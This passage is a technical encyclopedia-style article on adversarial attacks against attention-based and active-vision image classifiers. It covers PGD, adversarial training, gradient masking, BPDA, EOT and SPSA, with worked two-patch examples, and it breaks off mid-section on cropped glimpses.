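# Adversarial robustness of attention-based and active-vision models

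## Adversarial perturbations and models that look in steps

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a machine-learning model errs. In image classification, the change is often too faint for a person to notice, yet the model assigns the altered picture to the wrong class, sometimes with high confidence. Most of the models that researchers have attacked this way process the whole image at once. Other models process a series of partial views. Each view may be a small window cut from the image, a version that is sharp in one spot and coarse around it, or a version that weights some regions above others. Many of these models also use the views so far to compute where the next one should fall.

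The idea of looking in steps comes from the human eye, which sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze and moves several times a second. Engineers first adopted it to save computation. Some later suggested that such models might also be harder to fool, and testing this requires specifying exactly what an attacker may do.

### What counts as an attack

An early formal statement, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), starts from an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$. The attacker looks for the shortest change $r$ for which $f(x+r)=l$ while $x+r$ remains a valid image. Most later work fixes the size of the change instead and asks whether any change of that size causes an error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the condition as follows. The classifier gives each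 class $k$ a score $g_k$ and outputs the class with the highest score. For an image $x$ whose true class is $c$, an altered image $z$ is adversarial if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z)\le\varepsilon, \qquad z\in[0,1]^d.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $d(x,z)$ is a distance between the two images. The last condition keeps every pixel value in its valid range.

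Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of two distances. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels at once. The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so the attacker can change some values more if it changes others less. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 levels in each of them, or of 127 levels in just one.

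An adversarial attack is a meaningful test only if the perturbation budget is small. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may instead change pixels freely, but only inside a small region. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes patches that an attacker can print and place anywhere in a classifier's field of view. One patch works on any scene and makes the classifier ignore the other objects and output a class the attacker chooses.

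A full description of an attack, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls a threat model, covers the attacker's goal and knowledge as well as the limits on the change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must make it output one particular wrong class, which is harder. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) uses random targets in its tests on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, because an untargeted attack there can succeed by making the model confuse two similar breeds of dog. This choice is defensible, but it means the paper's accuracies can't be compared with accuracies under untargeted attack.

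In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker needs neither and computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, then tries it on the target model. This works because the same adversarial example often fools classifiers with different architectures or training data, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to weaker attackers, but not the reverse.

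Papers report clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly) and robust accuracy (the share of test images that it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget). Work on targeted attacks often also reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. A lower rate means a more robust model.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

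The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the L∞ version that Mądry and colleagues use, the attacker repeats the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the true label, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which the attacker does not change. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps this direction and discards the magnitude, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step size $\alpha$. A step can take the image outside the allowed set $\mathcal S$ around the original, so the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}$ returns it to that set. Under L∞, this means clipping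 each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The attack increases the loss, and "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack.

The same mathematics yields a defence. Adversarial training looks for weights that do well on the worst allowed version of each training image:

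$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation trains the weights to reduce that loss. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered images. If the inner problem were solved exactly, a very small loss would guarantee robustness to every perturbation in $\mathcal S$, but PGD only approximates the solution. Adversarial training needs several extra gradient computations for each weight update, and it lowers clean accuracy. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

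They then attacked the adversarially trained network in several ways, always with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ under L∞:

| Attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues | Where the attacker computes the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Copy of the network with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Separate adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, 1 step | The network itself | 56.1% |
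| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. An evaluator who tried only the transfer attack from the ordinary copy would have concluded that perturbations hardly affect the network.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack on an image proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget, but a failed attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower that bound. Nobody can check every possible image within the budget because there are far too many.

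The upper bound that an attack gives on a model's robust accuracy can be far above the true value. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that seeks the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search that uses no gradients. They ran it on 49 published models with deterministic defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. One model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, dropped from a reported 64.25% to zero. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group dropped only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

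A common cause of large drops is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider evaluations that use off-the-shelf attacks to be of very limited value. They ask for adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds a check on the attack. The evaluator modifies the defended model so that it is guaranteed to have adversarial examples, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure on the original model is not evidence of robustness.

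Adversarial training has held up under this scrutiny and improved. The top entry in a copy of the public leaderboard RobustBench in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, is a convolutional network from 2023 with 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its training used 50 million additional synthetic images. An architecture whose robustness is supposed to come from how it samples an image needs to outperform this network, or at least complement it.

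### How a glimpse model works

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, introduced the model that many later designs follow, the recurrent attention model. It keeps an internal state $h$, a vector of 256 numbers that accumulates information over a fixed number of steps $T$. With the step numbers shifted slightly for readability, one pass through the loop is

$$l_t\sim p\big(\cdot\mid f_l(h_{t-1})\big),\qquad g_t=f_g\big(\rho(x,l_t),\,l_t\big),\qquad h_t=f_h(h_{t-1},g_t).$$

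The model's gaze policy uses the location network $f_l$ to turn the previous state into a pair of coordinates, then draws the next fixation point $l_t$ from a Gaussian distribution centred there. The sensor $\rho$ extracts a glimpse of the image $x$ around $l_t$. The glimpse network $f_g$ combines the glimpse's content and position into a feature vector $g_t$, and the core network $f_h$ merges that vector into the state. After the last step, a linear layer and a softmax convert $h_T$ into class probabilities.

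In the simplest experiment, each glimpse was a single 8 × 8 patch of a 28 × 28 MNIST digit, or 64 of 784 pixels. With one glimpse, placed at random, the model misclassified 42.85% of the test digits. The error fell to 6.27% with two glimpses, 2.7% with three and 1.29% with six, about level with the 1.35% of a conventional network that received the entire digit. A seventh glimpse raised the error slightly. For larger images, the sensor took several square patches around the same point, each twice as wide as the one before, and shrank them all to the same size. With three patches at 12 × 12 pixels, it covered a window 48 pixels wide using 432 numbers.

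Mnih and colleagues tested the recurrent attention model on 100 × 100 images of digits cluttered with randomly placed fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses, the model had an error rate of 10.83%, compared with 16.51% for a small convolutional network. It learned to avoid irrelevant pixels, which suggests that it may also resist adversarial perturbations. However, an attacker places a perturbation where it does the most damage rather than at random.

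Training such a model runs into a difficulty that matters later for attacking it. Ordinary training computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss and passes this information backwards through the network. The choice of a glimpse interrupts the chain. The gradient through a discretely picked region is zero, as the *Survey on the attention based RNN model and its applications* (2016) explains, so the loss carries no information about which way the fixation point should have moved. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained the location network with REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning:

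$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi\big(l_t^i\mid h_{t-1}^i;\theta\big)\,\big(R^i-b_t\big).$$

The trainer runs the model $M$ times. The reward $R^i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is the expected reward. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each fixation point, and the baseline $b_t$ is the expected reward at step $t$. The rule makes the fixation points of better-than-expected runs more probable and those of worse-than-expected runs less probable. It doesn't need a gradient through the crop, but its gradient estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, and one reward at the end of a run gives little indication of which fixation helped. The other parts of the model learn by ordinary backpropagation from the correct labels.

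### Crop, foveation and soft attention

A crop keeps a window at full resolution and discards everything outside it, while foveation keeps a wider field but lets resolution fall with distance from the fixation point. The multi-scale sensor of the recurrent attention model is a rough version of foveation. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) built a smoother version, which resamples the image more densely near the fixation point than at the edge. Their model looks in steps without a gaze policy, processing the image from five preset fixation points and averaging the resulting scores.

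Soft attention limits the view by weighting. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, set it beside hard attention in a system that writes captions for photographs. A convolutional network first turns the image into feature vectors $a_1,\dots,a_L$, one for each of $L$ locations. An attention network gives each location a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$, and at every step the weights sum to one. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities, samples one location and passes on only its vector. Soft attention passes on the weighted sum

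$$\hat z_t=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_{t,i}\,a_i,$$

which equals the average that hard attention would produce over many draws. The sum is differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation suffices and REINFORCE becomes unnecessary. On the other hand, a soft-attention model has to process every location, as *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) notes, and that gives up the saving in computation.

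An attacker cannot change the features of a glimpse by perturbing pixels outside its hard crop. Under soft attention, a perturbation anywhere in the image can affect the result, because the convolutional network processes every pixel before the attention weights are applied, and even locations with small weights contribute to the sum.

### Why partial views might help, and why they might not

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) is an early statement of the hopeful view that foveation makes models more robust. One argument for this view is that a glimpse contains only part of the perturbation, though how much this helps depends on the norm. Suppose a glimpse covers a quarter of the image. Under an L∞ budget, each pixel inside it may still change by the full $\varepsilon$, so the model avoids only the effect of the perturbation in the other three quarters. Under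 an L2 budget, a perturbation spread evenly over the image has only half its L2 norm inside the glimpse. But an attacker who can predict the window will concentrate the whole budget there. Random fixation points make the window harder to predict, and Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep freshly drawn random values secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

Resampling is another possible source of robustness, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels and may cancel out a fine-grained perturbation. If four adjacent values change by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels, their average stays the same, whereas a change of +8 in all four survives. Resampling can therefore disrupt perturbations that an attacker computed without regard to it. Testing whether it also limits an attacker who computes gradients through the resampling step requires an adaptive attack.

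Another argument for robustness is that a perturbation that fools one look may fail on the next. Similarly, Zoran and colleagues expected their sequential soft-attention model to resist local perturbations because its attention can cover large parts of the image and shift between steps. But if a model averages the scores from its looks, an attacker doesn't need to fool all of them. For example, if five looks each favour the true class by 2 points, shifting one of them to −9 is enough to outweigh the other four. The looks also usually share one set of weights, so they are likely to share weaknesses.

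However, the gaze policy may give the attacker something extra to attack. In the loop above, the image affects the output through both the content of each glimpse and the choice of the next fixation point. A perturbation in an early glimpse can send later glimpses to an uninformative corner without altering the object. Classifying from small windows does not rule this out. *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) describes a hard-attention model that classifies ImageNet photographs from windows of 77 × 77 pixels, but the network that chooses the windows uses a wider area of the image, so pixels outside all the chosen windows can still influence the choice.

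Zoran and colleagues observed something close to this in their own model, where some successful attacks drew attention away from the main object and towards structures elsewhere in the image that resembled the target class. They also say in a footnote that PGD may not be the best attack for sequential models, and that they used it, with many steps, for lack of a better alternative.

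## How attacks get gradients through a glimpse model, and how they fail to

PGD needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. For an ordinary classifier, backpropagation computes it by multiplying the derivatives of successive layers, from the output back to the image. In a glimpse model, a pixel can affect the loss by two routes: it can change the content of a glimpse that covers it, and it can change where a later glimpse falls. In the notation of the recurrent attention model, with a loss $L$ computed from the last state $h_T$,

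$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_t}\left(\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial l_t}\,\frac{dl_t}{dx}\right).$$

The factor in front of the brackets is the effect of glimpse $t$ on the loss when the other glimpses stay the same. Inside the brackets, the first term is the content route and the second is the gaze route, which runs through the fixation point $l_t$. If the attacker's software returns zero for $dl_t/dx$, PGD still runs without an error but treats the fixation points as constants. It then searches only for perturbations that damage the content of the glimpses, not for ones that move the fixation points.

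### A model with two patches

Suppose an image consists of a left patch with value $u=0.50$ and a right patch with value $v=0.42$, and the attacker may change each value by up to $\varepsilon=0.05$. The model looks left if $u\ge v$ and right otherwise. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so a negative margin is an error. The margin is $0.2+0.1u$ if the model looks left and $-0.3$ if it looks right. The right margin is constant because that patch contains nothing useful. On the unaltered image, the model looks left and gets a margin of 0.25.

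With the gaze held fixed, the derivative of the margin is 0.1 with respect to $u$ and zero with respect to $v$. PGD therefore lowers $u$ as far as it can, to 0.45, and leaves $v$ unchanged. Since 0.45 is still larger than 0.42, the model still looks left, the margin is 0.245, and the attack fails however many more steps it takes.

An adversarial example still exists. If the attacker also raises $v$ to 0.47, the model looks to the right and the margin is −0.3. The change to $v$ works only by moving the gaze, and the zero derivative doesn't capture that effect.

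Now replace the hard choice by a gradual one. Let $s=\sigma\big((v-u)/0.05\big)$ be the weight on the right patch, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. The margin becomes

$$\tilde m=(1-s)(0.2+0.1u)+s\,(-0.3).$$

At the original image $s$ is about 0.168, and the derivative for $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial\tilde m}{\partial v}=\frac{s(1-s)}{0.05}\,(-0.3-0.25)\approx 2.80\times(-0.55)\approx-1.5.$$

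The margin's derivative with respect to $u$ is about +1.6. To reduce the margin, the attacker raises $v$ and lowers $u$, and a single step of 0.05 gives $u=0.45$ and $v=0.47$. The original model, which makes a hard choice, misclassifies the resulting image.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

The hard version of the two-patch model is a case of gradient masking. Gradient masking can arise during training, for instance when a model learns weights for which the gradient points the wrong way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term obfuscated gradients for defences that mask gradients by design, and distinguishes three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because an operation is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices at test time, so the gradient from one run is a poor estimate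 of the average. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, typically those that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next.

A glimpse model can have all of these at once without anybody intending a defence.

### Where the gradient gets lost

Picking the highest-scoring location by argmax shatters the gradient, just as the comparison of $u$ and $v$ does. A slight change to the image almost always leaves the same location with the highest score, so the derivative is zero except at ties, where the fixation point jumps. The Saccader model computes a smooth probability for each of 361 possible locations but at test time looks at the most probable one. When Elsayed and colleagues attacked it with PGD, they used only the gradient from the classification network. The attack still pushed accuracy below 1%, so the lack of a gradient through the choice of location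 doesn't protect a model if its glimpses are easy to fool without moving them.

When a model samples its fixation point from a Gaussian, the draw can be written as $l_t=\mu_t+\sigma z$, where $\mu_t$ is the output of the gaze policy, $\sigma$ is now the spread of the Gaussian and $z$ is random noise. For a given $z$ this is differentiable in $\mu_t$. But REINFORCE doesn't need that derivative, so code written for it can treat the drawn location as a constant. *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks* (Kiritani and Ono, 2020) describes a model with a "what" pathway for classification and a "where" pathway for gaze. Kiritani and Ono computed the gradient for their PGD attack in the "what" pathway. The attack might still move the gaze by accident, but that gradient contained no information about how to move it.

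Random fixation points also make the gradient through the glimpse's content unreliable. If a glimpse covers a random tenth of the image, a given pixel gets a zero gradient in nine runs out of ten. After ten runs, the chance that no glimpse has covered that pixel is still 35%.

Rounding the glimpse position also blocks the gradient, but less visibly. Take a glimpse centred at horizontal position 3.4. With linear interpolation, the sensor returns $0.6\,I_3+0.4\,I_4$, where $I_3$ and $I_4$ are neighbouring pixel values, and the derivative with respect to the position is $I_4-I_3$. If the sensor first rounds 3.4 to 3, it returns $I_3$ and the derivative is zero. Interpolation restores a gradient, but that gradient only measures the effect of moving the glimpse by a fraction of a pixel and carries no information about a misleading object 40 pixels away. Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem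 by using preset fixation points. The input could not change where the model looked, so they could get the full gradient by backpropagating through the resampling step.

Some models make a chain of discrete decisions. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) tested two of them, FALcon and GFNet. FALcon starts from a grid of fixation points. At each point, a network chooses whether to expand the glimpse in one of four directions or switch to another point. Another step then keeps only the most confident of the resulting boxes. The gradient through each of these choices is zero.

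GFNet first classifies a shrunken copy of the whole image, then takes high-resolution glimpses until its confidence passes a threshold. A stopping rule like this can work against PGD, because weakening the first prediction can trigger another glimpse that lowers the loss PGD is meant to increase. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the first prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.85. As the attack lowers that probability towards 0.80, the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) rises from 0.16 to 0.22. Just below the threshold, the model takes another glimpse. If the new prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the loss drops to 0.05.

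Mukherjee and colleagues switched off the early-stopping rule and scored GFNet's final prediction, so their results apply to the model that always takes all its looks. With early stopping on, an attacker can also try to make the model's first prediction confidently wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues generated their perturbations on separate, ordinary networks, so no gradient passed through the glimpses.

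A long recurrent unroll weakens the gradient in a different way. The effect of an early glimpse on the loss is a product with one factor for every later step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial g_t}.$$

If each step of a 16-step model halves the gradient as it passes backward, the first glimpse's contribution shrinks by a factor of about 33,000. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, the contribution grows about 440-fold. PGD partly avoids the shrinkage problem because it uses only the sign of the gradient. But where an early and a late glimpse cover the same pixel, the late glimpse's larger contribution determines the sign, so PGD misses a perturbation that would have misdirected the gaze at the start.

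Zoran and colleagues found the length of the unroll a practical problem when they trained a soft-attention model with up to 16 steps and a loss on the last step only. For the 16-step version, they read the output at step 4 for the first 35 epochs (passes through the training data), at step 8 for the next 35, and then at step 16. Unlike a crop-based model, theirs attends to the same features of the whole image at every step, so the last step has a direct connection to every pixel.

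Placing the loss only on the last glimpse makes all these problems worse. Early glimpses affect the loss only through the recurrent state and the gaze. If gradients don't flow through the gaze and the state retains little information about the early glimpses, PGD concentrates on the pixels in the last few glimpses. If a stopping rule usually ends the run earlier, the attack optimises an output that the model in use usually does not compute.

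### BPDA and a soft gaze

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the standard remedy for shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real model forwards, including the non-differentiable step. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the missing derivative with that of a similar but differentiable function. If the step changes its input only a little, as rounding does, the attacker can use the identity function, whose derivative is 1. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out.

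For a gaze policy, the natural replacement for the argmax is a softmax, which generalizes the sigmoid to more than two options. The attacker then has to run the classifier on glimpses that the model didn't take, which isn't necessary with rounding. For example, to compute that moving the gaze to the right lowers the margin by 0.55, the attacker needs the margin at the patch on the right. This takes little extra computation in Saccader, because the network computes class scores for all 361 locations in one pass and the gaze policy already contains a softmax. For a model that can look anywhere at any size, the attacker would have to sample alternative glimpses.

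The attacker can also use the soft gaze in both the forward and backward passes, attacking a soft-attention version of the model and then trying the result on the original. This makes the optimization problem smoother, but a perturbation that fools the soft model may not fool the original. The two-patch model shows this when the budget is reduced to 0.03 and the 0.05 in the sigmoid is replaced by 0.2, which makes the choice more gradual. The best perturbation then gives the soft model a margin of −0.013, so the attack succeeds on that model, but the original still looks left, with a margin of 0.247. No perturbation within this budget can fool the original, because the two values start 0.08 apart and the attacker can close only 0.06 of the gap.

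Making the sigmoid steeper reduces the mismatch but also weakens the gradient, so a careful attacker tries several values. With 0.005 in place of 0.05, the derivative for $v$ is about −0.00001, and with 0.0005, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Against some of the defences in *Obfuscated Gradients*, using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes worked much worse than BPDA or failed entirely, which is a reason to keep the forward pass exact.

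### EOT, and what it misses when the image steers the gaze

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients. If the model applies a random transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal T$, the attacker optimises the average result over the draws. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal T}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)),$$

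so at every step the attacker runs the model $k$ times with fresh randomness and averages. The number of runs matters because PGD uses only signs. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 1 but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation is Gaussian, one run gives the correct sign 58% of the time, ten runs give it 74% of the time, and 100 runs 98%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ten runs per step were enough against one randomised network.

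The formula assumes that the distribution of $t$ doesn't depend on the image. This holds for crops at random positions. It fails for a learned gaze policy, where the image determines which fixation points are likely. For a single glimpse at location $l$, drawn with probability $\pi(l\mid x)$, the correct gradient has an additional term:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_{l\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[L(x,l)\big]=\mathbb E_{l\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,l)+L(x,l)\,\nabla_x\log\pi(l\mid x)\big].$$

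The extra term is the REINFORCE rule again, applied to the pixels instead of the weights. Suppose the two-patch model looks right with probability $s$. Without the extra term, the gradient for $v$ is zero in every run, whichever way the model looks, so it stays zero however many runs the attacker averages. The extra term is −0.84 when the model looks left and −4.99 when it looks right, and the average, weighted by how often each happens, is the −1.5 found above. The estimate is noisy, as it is in training, but the attacker can reduce the noise with more runs.

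Evaluating attacks on a randomised model also requires a rule for counting successes, since the same altered image may fool the model in one run and not in the next. The strictest rule in *Obfuscated Gradients* counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

### Attacks without gradients

Gradient-free attacks avoid backpropagation and use only the model's outputs. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all pixels at once in random directions. In the version that Zoran and colleagues describe, the attacker draws a vector $r$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates the loss on both sides of the current image, and estimates the gradient for pixel $j$ as

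$$\hat g_j=\frac{L(x+\delta r)-L(x-\delta r)}{2\delta\,r_j}.$$

The attacker averages this over many draws and takes a step as in PGD. Because the model runs normally each time, the estimate includes any effect of the perturbation on the gaze, the rounding and the stopping rule, provided that the probe size $\delta$ is large enough to trigger it. For the two-patch model, a probe of 0.01 never closes the gap between $u$ and $v$, so the estimate for $v$ is zero. A probe of 0.05 does close it in half of the directions:

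| Gradient method on the two-patch model | Derivative for $u$ | Derivative for $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with fixed gaze | 0.10 | 0 |
| EOT over a sampled gaze, without the extra term | 0.08 | 0 |
| Soft gaze on both passes | 1.62 | −1.54 |
| BPDA with the sigmoid on the backward pass | 1.64 | −1.54 |
| SPSA, $\delta=0.01$ | 0.10 | 0 |
| SPSA, $\delta=0.05$ | 2.8 | −2.7 |

With the settings that Elsayed and colleagues used, SPSA evaluates the model up to 819,200 times per image, so they limited their test to 3,906 images. The Boundary Attack needs only the model's predicted label, not its scores. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. Carlini and colleagues report that it often finds perturbations about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but with many more queries.

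They also warn that gradient-free attacks fail most often because the model is randomised. With SPSA, if the random fixation points alone make the loss vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\delta$ is 0.01, a single estimate contains noise with a standard deviation of about 35, which is far larger than the effect of any one pixel. A white-box attacker can run their own copy of the model and use the same random numbers for both evaluations in a pair. This removes most of the noise as long as the perturbation doesn't change the fixation points much. The attacker then repeats the procedure with other random numbers, as in EOT.

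### A loss on every glimpse

For long unrolls and stopping rules, the attacker can change the loss. If $o_t$ is the model's output after glimpse $t$, a suitable choice is

$$L_{\text{all}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,L(o_t,y),$$

with weights $w_t$ that the attacker sets. Each glimpse now has a short path to at least one term, so its gradient doesn't have to survive the whole unroll. The loss no longer has a cliff at the stopping threshold either, because the attacker computes every look whether or not the model would have stopped. GFNet makes this easy, as it produces a prediction at every step anyway.

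If a model stops after its first look on most images, the loss on that look needs a large weight $w_1$. If the model instead averages its scores over all looks, the attacker should use the loss on the average, because a sum of separate losses may waste budget on looks that don't need fooling. An attack succeeds only if it fools the unmodified model, with its own gaze and stopping rule, whatever loss and stand-ins the attacker used during the search.

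None of this fixes $dl_t/dx$. A loss on every glimpse with the gaze still frozen would leave the two-patch model looking left. An attacker therefore usually has to combine BPDA for the choice of location, EOT for its randomness, and a loss on every glimpse for the recurrence.

### Sanity checks

An evaluator can look for signs that an attack has run into masked gradients. The usual checks compare attacks whose relative strength is known in advance:

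- With an unlimited budget, an attack should bring accuracy to 0%, and a larger budget should never make it less successful.
- A white-box attack should beat a transfer attack, and also a gradient-free one.
- PGD with many steps should beat a single step. Beyond some number of steps the result should settle, so that doubling the number makes no difference.
- Random noise should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

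Carlini and colleagues recommend making these comparisons image by image, because averages can hide a group of images on which the weaker attack wins. The check failed for a network that Elsayed and colleagues tested, which classifies from 77 × 77 windows across the entire image. With $\varepsilon=2/255$ under L∞, PGD reduced its accuracy from 72.0% to 5.5%, whereas SPSA reduced it to 0.6%. PGD alone would therefore have made the network look more robust than it was. A frozen gaze can't explain PGD's weaker result, because the network has no gaze policy.

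Passing the checks proves much less. The fixed-gaze attack on the two-patch model passes the test with an unlimited budget, because once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.08, lowering $u$ alone takes it below $v$, the gaze moves and the model errs. Its success rate also never falls as the budget grows, and it does as well with many steps as with one. But an attack that moves both values needs only a little more than 0.04, so an evaluator who relied on the fixed-gaze attack would report the model as twice as robust as it is.

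Random starting points would expose the problem in this tiny example. If PGD starts from a random point within the budget of 0.05, $v$ lies above 0.45 in a fifth of the starts, and the attack can then succeed by lowering $u$. But if $u$ and $v$ are averages over 100 pixels each, with the same budget for every pixel, the random changes within a patch nearly cancel out, and a start with $v$ above 0.45 is about ten standard deviations away from typical. An attacker with the right gradient can still find the adversarial example as easily as before, but one who relies on random starts will almost never find it. For a model with a gaze policy, it therefore makes sense to record the fixation points before and after an attack. If they never move, the attack has probably not tested the gaze policy.

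Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation and expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item. The checks compare attacks with one another, and all the attacks may miss the same weakness.

An attack can stop improving and still be far from the strongest one available. Zoran and colleagues tested their strongest 16-step model on ImageNet with randomly chosen target classes. Accuracy under PGD was 46.65% after 250 steps and 46.11% after 1,000, and using 10,000 steps or 100 random restarts made almost no further difference. SPSA did worse than PGD, as expected, and plots of the loss for models of this type looked smooth. But replacing PGD's signed updates with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel, lowered accuracy to 36.83% with the same 250 steps. Two adversarially trained networks without the attention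 mechanism lost about 11 points in the same comparison, so the attention model kept its lead. For all three models, the accuracy at which PGD settled reflected a limit of the attack.

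## Cropped and shrunken glimpses

A perturbation is computed for the exact pixels of a full photograph, so if a model crops or resizes the photograph before classifying it, the altered pixels reach the network at different positions and scales. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* measured how much of the perturbation's effect remains. Its "foveation" is a plain crop resized to the network's usual input size, without the coarse surround that the word normally implies. The experiments tested three convolutional networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the five with the highest scores.

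### Why a crop can weaken a perturbation

The paper's explanation starts from the idea that a network behaves almost linearly close to a given image. If $w$ is the vector of weights of that linear approximation for the true class, a perturbation $r$ changes the score from $w\cdot x$ to $w\cdot x+w\cdot r$. Cropping and resizing is also a linear operation, $T$, so the score after the crop is roughly

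$$f\big(T(x+r)\big)\approx w\cdot T(x)+w\cdot T(r).$$

The network is trained on objects at many positions and sizes, so the term for the clean image, $w\cdot T(x)$, should hardly change. The perturbation doesn't look like an object, so this training shouldn't make the network respond to it in the same way after it has been moved or enlarged. The harmful term, $w\cdot T(r)$, should therefore shrink.

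Any accuracy recovered by cropping around the object probably comes mostly from the change of position and scale, rather than from removing the part of the perturbation that lies in the background. In an experiment with masks, AlexNet's accuracy fell almost as far when the perturbation was kept only inside the box around the object as it did with the whole perturbation. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when the perturbation was kept only in the background. A crop around the object therefore keeps the more harmful part.

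The recovery was large:

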